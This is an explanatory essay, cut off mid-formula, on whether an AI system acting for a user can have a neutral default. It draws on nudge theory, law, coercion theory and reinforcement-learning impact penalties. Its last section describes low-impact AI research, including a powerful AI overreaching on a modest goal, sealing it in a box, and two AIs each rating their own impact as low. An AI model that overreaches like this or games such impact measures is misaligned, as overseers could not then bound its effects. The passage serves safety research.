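# Is there a neutral default when an AI system must choose for someone?

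## What a default is, and what calling one neutral can mean

AI systems often have to act for people who have not said what they want. A social media platform must put some post at the top of the screen, a shopping agent must pick a brand of coffee, and a chatbot must interpret a vague question. The default is what happens to a person when nobody makes an explicit choice. Engineers, lawmakers and philosophers have all looked for a default that favors nothing in particular, such as showing the newest posts first or doing nothing at all. Such a default is usually called "neutral", but the word has several meanings, and a default can be neutral in one sense and clearly partial in another.

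Suppose a traveler in Lyon asks an AI assistant to book her a train to Paris on Friday, without giving a price limit or a time. Three trains have seats. The 06:04 costs €35 and takes nearly four hours, the 10:00 costs €92 and takes two hours, and the 17:30 costs €58 and takes two and a half hours. An assistant that books the cheapest seat puts her on the 06:04, and one that books the fastest train puts her on the 10:00. Her request supports either booking equally well.

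The assistant could also hold off. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents on long research tasks, sorts their responses to an incomplete query into three types: asking the user, stating an assumption and going ahead, and answering as if nothing were missing. Each has a drawback for the traveler. A question takes a minute of her time, and if she is in a meeting, she may lose the €35 seat to another buyer. A stated assumption helps only if she reads it while she can still cancel. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unstated assumption, in which a user without a car books a place to stay based on a travel plan and only then discovers that the plan assumes driving. If the assistant refuses outright, the traveler has no ticket while fares rise.

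Asking her questions does not hand the whole decision back to her either. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing AI agents, classes "book a flight" as an instruction that needs more information before it is a valid goal. The more capable agent in its example chats with the user about the route, time, airline and ticket class. That list omits price and emissions, so an agent that asked only those questions would still settle both itself. Those choices can reflect values that nobody mentioned. Pickering (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, counts selecting travel plans among the everyday tasks that people bring to AI assistants, and environmentalism among the values that may be implicit in the result.

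### Default, baseline and counterfactual

The terms "baseline" and "counterfactual" often appear alongside "default", and people often confuse them. A baseline is the state or course of events against which someone measures an effect, a harm or an influence. A counterfactual is what would have happened if something had been different, for example if the assistant had not acted. The default determines which train the traveler gets, and comparing that train with the baseline shows whether the choice helped or harmed the traveler.

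Suppose the assistant books the €92 train. If the traveler would otherwise have bought the €58 evening seat herself, the assistant cost her €34 and got her to Paris eight hours sooner. If she would have put off booking until Thursday night and found only a €110 seat, the assistant saved her €18. Both comparisons are with what would have happened without the assistant, but she loses money in one and saves it in the other. Nobody can observe what she would have done, because she did use the assistant, so someone has to estimate it, perhaps from her past bookings or from what similar travelers do.

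Many baselines are counterfactuals of this kind, but others are facts about the past, such as her bank balance an hour before the booking.

One rule can be both a default and a baseline. "Book nothing until she confirms" is a default because it fixes what she gets if she never replies. An engineer might also use it as a baseline, measuring how much the assistant changed her day compared with booking nothing. Similarly, a feed with the newest posts on top is a default when a platform shows it to every new user, and a baseline when a researcher measures how much more often some other ranking shows political posts. This double role deserves some suspicion, because measuring from the default counts every departure from it as influence but treats the default itself as having none, however much it shapes what people see.

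### Three senses of "neutral"

European Union law already defines neutrality for something close to the train case. *Regulation (EC) No 80/2009* (2009) is a code of conduct for the computer systems through which travel agents book flights and some trains. Agents must show consumers a "neutral display" unless a consumer has indicated a preference that calls for another one. The ranking criteria may not depend, directly or indirectly, on the carrier's identity. Within that limit, the agent chooses whether to rank trips by fare or to list non-stop trips first, by departure time, and then all other trips by length of journey. Under the time-based order, if the system offers trains between the two cities, the best-ranked train or combined air-rail service must appear on the first screen.

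In May 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing this code. The proposal keeps the ban on ranking by operator and lengthens the list of permitted default orders, which would include final price, travel time, greenhouse gas emissions, departure time and accessibility for people with disabilities. One booking site could list the €35 train first and another the €92 train first, and both displays would be legally neutral.

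This is a form of procedural neutrality, because the rule that picks the option does not refer to the option's content or to whom it favors. The European rules are neutral in this sense between train companies but not between trips, because price and travel time are features of a trip. A site that sorts by price favors slow, cheap trains whoever runs them. A claim of neutrality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which parties or options it covers.

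A rule has neutrality of effect if it leaves people's outcomes, beliefs or relative positions unchanged from some baseline, so anyone who claims this kind of neutrality has to pick a baseline first. In *Liberal Neutrality*, the political philosopher Alan Patten (2012), writing about states rather than software, says a policy breaches neutrality of effects if, "relative to an appropriate baseline", it makes some conception of the good life more or less successful and no other policy offsets the difference.

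A rule has neutrality of justification if people can defend it without assuming that one contested set of values is right. The 2026 proposal does not attempt this on one point. It would have booking sites display emissions data partly to encourage a shift toward lower-emission travel, a goal that some travelers reject. Even a rule with a more neutral justification will be neutral only over some range of values. *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a neutrality principle based on equality or individual autonomy cannot also be neutral about those values.

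Writers label the kinds of neutrality differently. Patten says that his "neutrality of justification" is roughly what the philosopher Richard Arneson called "neutrality of procedure". *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which applies the idea of neutrality to AI, uses John Rawls's list of procedural neutrality, neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect. Patten himself favors neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally and is close to procedural neutrality as defined here.

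The train booking shows that a choice can be neutral in one of the three senses without being neutral in the others. Suppose the assistant picks one of Friday's three trains at random. The draw ignores price, time and operator, so it is procedurally neutral between trips and between companies. Its effects are uneven, however. If one company runs the 06:04 and the 17:30 and a rival runs the 10:00, the company with two trains gets two-thirds of such bookings on average, whatever its share was before. The traveler pays about €62 on average, even though a €35 seat is available. The draw is also hard to justify to everyone. Its defender must hold that each train deserves an equal chance, although a draw between companies would be just as random and would raise the 10:00 train's chance from one in three to one in two. The defender must also take the view that a €57 difference in fare is no reason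 to prefer one train to another.

The assistant could instead spread its bookings so that each company keeps last year's share of passengers. Measured against last year, this rule is neutral in its effect on the companies. But the assistant has to use company names to follow it, and defending it requires believing that last year's shares deserve protection. A rule can also be neutral in its justification without being neutral in the other two ways. Suppose a fourth train matches the 10:00 in every respect except that it costs €70. People with very different values could accept the rule "Never book a train when an otherwise identical one is cheaper", though it refers to price and takes passengers away from whoever charges €92. It also settles few choices. For example, it gives no guidance between the dawn train at €35 and the evening train at €58.

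Patten finds the same gaps in public policy. In one of his cases, a local authority opens a field to any group for the team sport of its choice. Softball players and cricketers have identical rights to use it, but there are too few cricketers for a game, so equal treatment has unequal effects. In another case, legislators give one religion official status because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, without judging whether the religion is true. Their justification is neutral by Patten's definition, but the policy openly favors one religion.

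The same split appears more formally in work on language models. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) propose eight techniques for approximating a neutrality that they think no system can fully reach. One of them, uniform neutrality, requires that M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the system M should respond to an input x in roughly the same way whether it comes with metadata K or metadata L. Another, reflective neutrality, matches the system's leaning to the user's. The two conflict when the metadata describe the user. Applied to trains, uniform neutrality would book a student and an executive on the same train, while reflective neutrality would book the student on one at dawn and the executive on one at ten.

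The three senses also call for different evidence. An auditor can check procedural neutrality by reading the rule, if the company discloses it. Neutrality of effect has to be measured, and Fisher and colleagues note that the consequences of an action are uncertain. They add that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's true intent, which is a reason to test a justification by whether it holds up as an argument, regardless of what its author privately intended.

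### Rules that do not optimize

Several popular candidates for a neutral default are non-optimizing rules, meaning they do not search for the option that scores highest on some objective. The standard examples are showing the newest posts first, choosing at random and doing nothing. Booking the cheapest train is an optimizing rule, because the assistant compares fares and takes the lowest. So is engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since newest first could be described as maximizing the timestamp. It still counts as non-optimizing because nobody offers the timestamp as a measure of what is good for the reader or profitable for the platform, and sorting by it requires no prediction about the reader.

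Such a rule is appealing because it seems to take the designer's goals out of the choice. When an assistant books by score, somebody wrote the score, and the traveler has reason to wonder whether it includes a commission from the train company. The Commission's 2026 proposal addresses that worry by barring paid prominence as a default ranking criterion; a site would be able to apply it only if the user asks. A commission cannot affect a fair draw. Users can check a chronological order against the clock times, and the order doesn't require a profile of anyone. It also avoids a familiar failure of optimizing systems, which is to maximize a number that only roughly represents what people want.

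Designers still have decisions to make when the default is a random draw or newest first. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of common claims about AI, observes that people often regard digital systems as neutral and objective, although their designers always have to make decisions about data, processing and outputs. Before a system can pick a train at random, somebody has to decide whether the list includes a night service, a trip with three changes, or trains from a company that has not signed a contract with the booking site. Sorting by newest first requires a decision about whether a repost counts as new.

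### The four main candidates

The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. It is the usual alternative to engagement-based ranking. In the train case, the closest equivalent is a plain timetable.

Inaction means the system leaves things as they are, so the traveler gets no ticket. Formal models of AI agents often include a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing during one time step. Designers can then subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward. The penalty is proportional to how far the agent moves the world from a baseline, such as the state that no-ops would have produced.

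One baseline for measuring a system's influence on a person is what she would have wanted or believed had she never used it. We compare that with what she wants or believes after using it. Preferences also change without the system, and that part of the change is called the natural shift.

The preset option is whatever applies unless someone changes it, such as a second-class ticket, a ticked box for travel insurance, or enrollment in an employer's pension plan. Unlike the other candidates, it can be anything the designer chooses. Any neutrality it has must come from how the designer chose it or how easily people can switch.

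The same questions apply to all four: who set the default, what it depends on, whom it favors, and whether a different, equally reasonable choice would reverse the verdict. Even with a timetable, a company or a legislature decided to sort by time. A chronological feed depends on which accounts a person follows and how often they post, and the comparison with a person's life without the system depends on somebody's estimate of what that life would have been. Inaction suits a traveler who may not go after all, but it hurts one who must be in Paris on Friday. For the €92 ticket, a different choice would reverse the verdict: the assistant either cost the traveler €34 or saved her €18, depending on how one believes her Friday would have gone without it.

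## Arguments in philosophy, law and economics about whether a default can be neutral

Economists, lawyers and philosophers were arguing about neutral defaults long before people asked software to make choices for them. Most of their examples involve cafeterias, pension plans, contracts and working hours. They disagree about whether a person who sets a default can avoid steering the people who end up with it, and about whether deliberate steering is worse than accidental steering.

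### The inevitability argument

The best-known argument that nobody can avoid it comes from an economist and a legal scholar, Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*. They imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put something first. They apply the same reasoning to pension plans, and repeat it in their book *Nudge* (2008). In outline:

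1. Somebody has to decide what happens to people who do not choose. An employer must either enroll silent employees in the pension plan or leave them out, and no law of nature makes leaving them out the starting point.
2. That decision changes what many people end up with, because people tend to stay where they start.
3. Over some range of options, people have no settled preference that existed before the arrangement, so a planner cannot simply copy what they would have chosen anyway.
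4. A planner who does not aim at people's welfare must pick at random or aim at something else, and those alternatives are worse.
5. Planners should therefore choose the arrangement most likely to make people better off, and let anyone opt out easily.

The first two steps alone show that influence is unavoidable. The conclusion about welfare needs more, and a shift in the meaning of "paternalism" makes it look easier to reach than it is. Thaler and Sunstein first call a policy paternalistic if it is selected with the goal of influencing people's choices for their own good. Later they write that paternalism, "in the form of effects on individual choices", is often unavoidable. But a policy can have such effects without that goal. For example, a director who arranges the food to suit the kitchen staff influences the diners without having any view about their diet.

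*The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* (Ivanković and Moles, 2025) separates claims about the inevitability of choice environments, choice architecture and nudges. A choice environment is the surroundings in which a person chooses. Choice architecture is a choice environment that someone has consciously arranged with its effects on behavior in mind. A nudge, in Thaler and Sunstein's sense, is choice architecture that is easy to resist and helps people toward their own ends. Only the influence of choice environments is plainly inevitable, and opponents of nudging never denied it.

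Thaler and Sunstein also argue against two ways an employer might try to stay neutral. If the employer sets no default and makes every employee choose, they answer that this is just another rule the employer imposes, and that many employees would rather not have to choose. Setting the default that the majority would pick may not work either, because the majority's choice may depend on the default. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer version for lawyers, illustrates this with a study of law students. The students would give up a median of $6,000 in salary to get two extra weeks of vacation, but they wanted $13,000 to surrender the same two weeks when the law gave them a waivable right to them.

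A planner could instead pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. This at least reflects what people do, but a low opt-out rate can mean that people are content or that they never got around to the form. Asking what people would want "as judged by themselves", Sunstein's criterion for a good nudge, doesn't help much either, because a nudge can change their judgment. Sunstein (2024) asks whether to use the judgment people make before the nudge or after it. Suppose an assistant keeps booking a traveler on the 06:04 until she comes to like early trains. She might object to the default in January but approve of it by June.

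Planners can also appeal to the choices people would make with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. These hypothetical choices can provide that standard only if people have a stable ranking of options that their errors obscure, and Thaler and Sunstein say people often lack such a ranking.

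There is sometimes a neutral default. The University of Chicago had to decide whether staff would pay for parking from pre-tax or after-tax income unless they said otherwise. Parking cost up to $1,200 a year, and paying from pre-tax income saved everyone money. That default is easy to justify to everyone, but the example settles few other questions about defaults.

### Unavoidable influence and deliberate steering

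The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010), whose essay Collins quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), accept that something will always shape people's choices, and that where shaping is unavoidable, it must be permissible. They object to shaping choices on purpose. An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives her employees a new option, but if she studies their inertia and designs the enrollment rule around it, she is using a weakness in their reasoning to get the result she wants. Even if the employees would have been just as inert without her, Hausman and Welch write, "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another".

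On this view, two assistants could show a traveler the same list of trains, with the 10:00 first, and deserve to be judged differently. One uses whatever order the railway's database returns. The other puts the 10:00 first because its developer has learned that tired users accept the first result. The traveler is equally likely to book the 10:00 either way, but only in the second case has somebody used her tiredness to get her to book it. Hausman and Welch do not object to measures such as cooling-off periods, which counteract errors without pushing people toward one option.

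Ivanković and Moles think the difference between choosing an arrangement and leaving one in place disappears once the person in charge can reliably predict the effects. In their version of the cafeteria example from *Nudge*, the manager, Carolyn, is an expert who knows how customers will respond to her layout, to a random one and to the one she inherited. When a customer complains of manipulation, she can answer that she had to pick some layout and knew what each would do. The cafeteria then fires her, and a skeleton staff without her expertise happens to set up nearly the same layout. Her successor, James, is as expert as she was. He sees what the layout will do and happily leaves it alone. If the customer had a grievance against Carolyn, it is hard to see why he has none against James.

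The conclusion is narrower than Thaler and Sunstein's. It gives an arrangement no credit merely for being left untouched, but it leaves open whether Carolyn should promote salad, profit or nothing in particular. It also does not cover a manager called Naïve Bill, who knows the effect of only one layout and could have refrained from trying it out. Many online platforms are in Carolyn's position because they run experiments on their users and know roughly how each ordering affects clicks and time spent. A platform with such results cannot claim that it chose to show the newest posts first in ignorance of the effects. But a company could avoid blame under this argument by not measuring the effects, so anyone who accepts the argument probably needs to add a separate duty to find out.

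Hausman and Welch's ideal is rational persuasion, which means giving people facts and arguments and letting them decide. In a cafeteria, they would prefer placards with nutritional information to putting the healthy food first. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, replies that the food behind the placards still has to be in some order. She also retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon, who defended a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She wanted him to tell her whether to take a plea deal. He insisted that the decision was hers, went through the pros and then the cons, and finished by saying that the deal "wouldn't be total justice". She was ready to refuse it. She accepted it after a more experienced colleague took her through the same considerations but left the disadvantages of a trial until last, said slightly more about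 the remote chance of jail and dropped the line about justice.

Simon had tried hard to leave the choice to his client, but his presentation still seems to have tipped it. An AI assistant that declines to recommend a train and "just lists the options" has the same problem. The case is consistent with Hausman and Welch's view that a difference in aim remains even if no persuasion is ever purely rational. Someone who tries to inform and fails has done something different from someone who sets out to exploit inattention. Their argument gives reasons to care about how a default came about, although Thaler and Sunstein give reasons to doubt that any origin makes it harmless.

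### Law as the hidden starting point

Thaler and Sunstein remark that paternalism usually seems absent when a starting point looks so natural that nobody notices its effects. Sunstein had made a similar charge against the US Supreme Court in "Lochner's Legacy" (1987). The case in the title, *Lochner v. New York* (1905), concerned a state law that barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. According to Reason's *Lochner and Liberty*, the Court struck down the limit 5–4 because it violated the liberty of contract that the justices found in the Constitution.

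*Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein, 2003) summarizes Sunstein's diagnosis of the *Lochner* decision, which differs from the usual complaint that the judges overrode a legislature. In Sunstein's view, the justices took the market order under the common law, the rules judges had built up on property, contract and injury, to be part of nature, and measured state action against it. They therefore counted a cap on hours as interference and the absence of a cap as leaving people alone. But the state had already shaped the terms on which the two sides met. A baker accepts a 12-hour day partly because property law gives the employer the ovens and contract law makes the bargain binding.

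Sunstein and Thaler quote a similar point about accidents from the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. When a driver injures someone and the victim bears the cost, "it is not because God so ordained it". The state has given the driver a right not to pay, and it will stop the victim's friends from collecting by force. Employment law also has to give the initial right to one side. If employers may dismiss people at will, workers have to bargain for job security. If the law presumes that dismissal needs a good cause, employers have to bargain for the freedom to fire.

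Bernstein disputes the historical accuracy of Sunstein's account, and the Court of that era did uphold some laws that replaced common-law rules, including New York's workers' compensation statute in 1917. Whatever the justices believed, the existing distribution is one legal arrangement among several and needs a defense like any other. One may well be available, for instance that people have planned their lives around the current rules. The assistant that spreads its bookings to preserve last year's market shares also needs a defense, because those shares partly reflect track-access rules and subsidies, and preserving them prolongs the effects of those policies.

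### Threats, offers and the course of events

The choice of baseline can also change whether we judge someone to be under pressure. In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing what a proposal would do to the recipient with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal that would leave the recipient worse off than this baseline is a threat, and one that would leave them better off is an offer.

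Nozick's hard case is an owner who regularly beats his slave. The owner says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if, and only if, the slave now does a certain task. This is an offer when compared with the expected course of events, which includes a beating, but a threat when compared with the morally required course, which includes neither beatings nor slavery. Nozick settles the conflict by using whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

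This gives the answer most people want, but it makes the baseline depend on a preference, and a preference that shifts with the starting position can hardly give a planner a fixed point. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, sets out the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to using the expected course of events instead. A merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than they expected to be, yet he is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative, which the handout calls the subtraction baseline, removes the proposer's own contribution. Customers would have no goods without the merchant, so even his higher price is an offer, whereas the slave would not be beaten without the owner and so still faces a threat.

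Subtraction compares a proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. This resembles a popular baseline for AI systems, the person's life without the system. It gives a strange result when whoever makes the proposal has a duty to help. Suppose a boat owner tells a drowning swimmer that he will pull her out for €10,000. She would drown without him, so his proposal counts as an offer under subtraction. But if he was obliged to rescue her anyway, he is threatening to withhold something he owes her.

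The same ambiguity can arise with ordinary software. A free map app might announce that it will stop working for anyone who does not share their location history. Users who expected free maps will see this as a threat, while the company may say that it never owed anybody free maps and is offering a trade. Each side is applying a recognizable baseline, and the app's default settings do not establish which one is right.

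Another approach is to look at the person making the proposal. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes, typically against a baseline, and contrasts them with accounts that focus on the coercer. Focusing on the coercer is close to how Hausman and Welch judge nudges. It reduces the need for a baseline but gives less information about how badly off the person ends up.

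### A test for status quo bias

People may also defend an existing default simply because it exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

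The reversal test for status quo bias applies to anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both have bad consequences overall has to explain why the current value cannot be improved on. Bostrom and Ord reason that a quantity with a wide range of possible values usually has few local optima, meaning points from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

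Suppose a shopping assistant asks for confirmation before spending more than €50, and its product manager opposes both €40 and €60. Bostrom and Ord, whose own subject is the enhancement of human intelligence, discuss four kinds of answer, and three of them carry over fairly well:

- **Adaptation.** A process that selects for good values may have produced the current one. Evolution plausibly did this for the ratio of heart size to body size. Years of adjusting the limit in response to complaints might have done it for the €50.
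- **Transition costs.** The new value may be better but not worth the switch, as with the metric system in the United States.
- **Risk.** The likely gain may be small and the possible loss large, for instance if a higher limit attracts thieves.

Their remaining answer relies on the view that we owe benefits only to people who exist, or will exist, whatever we decide. This view matters for decisions about genetics but hardly at all for setting a spending limit.

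Bostrom and Ord answer worries about transition costs with a second thought experiment. A poison gets into the water supply and slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and doctors offset the damage with a permanent genetic therapy. Years later the poison is about to clear, which will leave people smarter than they were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord argue that the same increase would therefore have been good without the poison. The equivalent for the assistant would be inflation gradually making €50 a tighter limit. If the manager saw no reason to adjust the limit, that would cast doubt on an earlier refusal to tighten it deliberately.

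The test is weaker for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. It also needs a scale with two directions, so it can't be applied to a choice like "newest first or ranked by predicted interest". Bostrom and Ord confine it to consequences, so it doesn't address objections to who is making the change or by what right. And a manager who fails the test learns only that €50 lacks a good defense, not whether to raise or lower the limit.

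### Defaults that people are meant to reject

The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner (1989) pointed out that a default can be useful because it suits somebody badly. They were writing about gaps in contracts, which courts were conventionally advised to fill with the term that most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that at least one party dislikes, to give that party a reason to say what it wants. They called this a penalty default.

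One of their examples is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a broken mill shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a carrier has ten customers. Nine would lose £10 from a delay, and one, a mill, would lose £500. If the default is full compensation and the carrier can't tell the customers apart, it has to charge each of them for the average loss of £59. The mill then has no reason to reveal its higher risk, since the others are paying for part of its cover. If the default covers only the ordinary £10, the mill has to tell the carrier about its higher risk and pay for protection, and the carrier learns which parcel needs care.

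"Book nothing until she gives a price limit" could work as a penalty default for the traveler going to Paris. The rule is meant to get the limit from her, not to match what she wants, and its effect is not neutral. It works only if she knows the rule and can answer in time. A commercial shipper probably has a lawyer, but a traveler in a meeting with her phone on silent would be penalized for missing the question. Ayres and Gertner's reasoning suggests putting the burden on the better-informed party, which is not always the user. She knows her budget, but the assistant's developer knows whether it receives a commission from a train company. A rule that let her cancel for free unless the developer had disclosed the commission would get that information from the developer.

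### Drawing lots

Choosing at random is one way to try to avoid the dispute. Ivanković and Moles quote the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson's view that under a random layout no person is "under anyone else's control". They doubt that the idea always makes sense, because it is hard to say what a randomized park would be, and a doctor cannot sensibly randomize how she explains a diagnosis. Lichtenberg adds that a random order also creates nudges, because some dish still comes first. Software can, however, draw a new order for each user, so that the advantage of coming first evens out across the options over time.

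Even then, the odds depend on how someone groups the options, as they did with trains and train companies. Suppose a user asks an assistant to order dinner without giving any preferences. Ten restaurants are open, eight serving pizza and two serving Thai food. If the assistant picks a restaurant at random, the user gets pizza 80% of the time. If it first picks a cuisine at random and then a restaurant within it, the user gets pizza 50% of the time. If six of the pizza restaurants belong to one chain and the other four restaurants are independent, there are five owners, and picking an owner at random first gives pizza 60% of the time.

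| What the assistant draws first | Chance of pizza | Chance of Thai | Chance for each Thai restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restaurant | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| A cuisine | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| An owner | 60% | 40% | 20% |

If a group contains *n* of the *N* options and there are *G* groups, its chance of being chosen is *n*/*N* in a draw by option and 1/*G* in a draw by group. The two are equal only when the group contains the average number of options per group. The same problem arises in probability theory with the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities that nobody has a reason to distinguish. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities.

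Each draw is procedurally neutral only among the things it counts. A draw by cuisine, for example, gives each Thai restaurant four times the chance of each pizza place. The person who picks the grouping can calculate these chances in advance, which puts her in Carolyn's position. Businesses can exploit the grouping too. A pizza kitchen that lists itself under three names raises its chance in a draw by listing from 10% to 25%.

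### The case for a fixed procedure

A defender of procedural neutrality can concede nearly everything above, including that any rule has effects, that somebody wrote it, and that a different rule would have favored different people. The defender still argues that a fixed rule, applied without regard to who benefits, is better than letting the chooser decide case by case what is good for everyone.

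One argument for sorting by a known rule, such as departure time or price, is predictability. A traveler who knows that a list is sorted by departure time can scroll down to the evening trains. She cannot correct for an order based on an assistant's guess about her welfare, because she does not know which options it favors. Another argument is equal treatment. A train company low on a list sorted by price can move up by cutting its fares, and its rivals have the same opportunity. Cutting fares will not move it up if the list depends on the operator's name.

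The remaining part, probably the weightiest, concerns power. Sunstein and Thaler grant that the risks of mistake and overreach by government are "real and sometimes serious", and they rely on the right to opt out to contain them. But defaults are effective because people tend not to opt out, and this also weakens the safeguard. Farrell (2011) says in *Nudge and Democracy* that his article with Cosma Shalizi objects to nudging's lack of feedback, not to coercion. People who do not notice that they were steered will not report that the steering went badly. A contributor to Cato Unbound argues that the risk of leading to more intrusive policies should count against each such policy. A rule that forbids the chooser to consider whom an option favors reduces these dangers, whatever her intentions.

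The rule's effects are still not neutral, and some of the power moves to whoever writes the rule. A dominant railway that lobbied for sorting by departure time, knowing that it runs the most trains, would be steering travelers just as a cafeteria manager does. The best answer from the rule's defenders is that people can write a rule once, in public, before anyone knows the particular cases, while discretion produces thousands of decisions that nobody outside the company sees. In the dinner example, the assistant's developer would have to announce in advance whether the draw goes by restaurant, cuisine or owner, and the two Thai restaurants could object while there was still time to change it.

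## Doing nothing as a baseline: formal models and gridworld tests

Doing nothing is about the simplest fixed rule an AI system could follow. Researchers have studied it most closely in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most of this work uses inaction as a baseline rather than a default. The agent may act, but an impact penalty reduces its reward when it departs from that baseline.

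*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to carry a box across a room without breaking vases. Its designer can easily reward it for arriving, but may not think to tell it to avoid the vases. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. A general penalty for changing things covers what the designer forgot.

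### The impact penalty

With an impact penalty, the agent receives at each time step

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and *β* is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose that breaking a vase or an egg costs 5 points. If walking around the vase costs 1 point in lost time, the agent walks around it. It will still break two eggs for an omelette worth 50 points, because there is no other way to make one.

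Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this approach for very powerful AI systems, which might take a modest goal too far, for instance by shutting down the internet to stop spam. Their formula is *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores the task, *R* is the penalty for impact and *μ* is the weight on that penalty. They put an upper limit on *u* but none on *R*, so that success at the task cannot outweigh unlimited disruption.

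Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make that a real possibility, they imagine that the "on" signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it predicts if the signal gets through with those it predicts if the signal is blocked. The two worlds would differ in the position of nearly every atom, so the designers pick millions or billions of broader measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, *R* is the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these values.

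This baseline requires extra conditions. If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the AI would soon be running in the baseline world too. News that the AI was running could also change the world, whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making the AI disregard any later attempts to turn it on, and sealing it in a box so that nobody can see whether it is active. People in the resulting baseline do not react as they normally would.

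A low-impact AI would also be useless in some emergencies. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and people asked the AI to aim a laser at it, the penalty would stop the AI from helping, because saving the planet is an enormous departure from the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein's workaround uses two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for the laser and considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI rates its own impact as low.

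### Three baselines

Later researchers mostly replaced "never turned on" with the no-op, or doing nothing for one time step. They compare three baselines:

- The **starting-state baseline** is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The **inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken a no-op at every step since then.
- The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken a no-op in place of its latest action only.

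Suppose a robot starts tidying an office at 9:00 and moves a chair at 9:30. The starting-state baseline is the office as it was at 9:00. The inaction baseline is the office as it would be at 9:30 if the robot had stood still since 9:00, including any changes the staff made in that time. The stepwise baseline is the office as it would be if the robot had done everything it did before 9:30 but had not moved the chair.

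Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise version in *Conservative Agency*. They point out that each baseline implies a different assumption about how the world came to suit the designer's real goals. The starting-state baseline assumes that the initial arrangement was good. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will produce good results, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes will keep adjusting to what the agent does. An engineer who picks one of the three is therefore taking a position on whether the world is in good order and on who or what keeps it that way.

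### Measuring the distance from a baseline

The penalty also needs a deviation measure, the *d* in the formula. The simplest one measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state *y* from state *x*, written *R*(*x*; *y*), as the highest achievable expected value of *γ*^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* and *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1. With *γ* = 0.99, a state that is certain to be ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and an unreachable state scores 0. In the undiscounted version, where *γ* = 1, reachability depends only on the chance of ever getting there. The unreachability measure is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′).

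This measure treats all irreversible changes alike. An agent that has broken one vase can never return to a baseline with every vase intact, so it already pays the maximum penalty of 1 and has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability fixes this by averaging over every state *x* that the world could be in:

*d* = average over all *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

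This penalty is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach the possible states, compared with the baseline. An example with two vases has four possible states: both intact, only the left broken, only the right broken, and both broken. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks the left vase, it can reach only two, so the undiscounted penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 3/4. The unreachability measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases.

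Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility, which looks at how well the agent could do at a set of other tasks. For each task's reward function *q*, let *V*(*s*) be the most reward an agent could collect if it started from state *s* and pursued that task. The measure is

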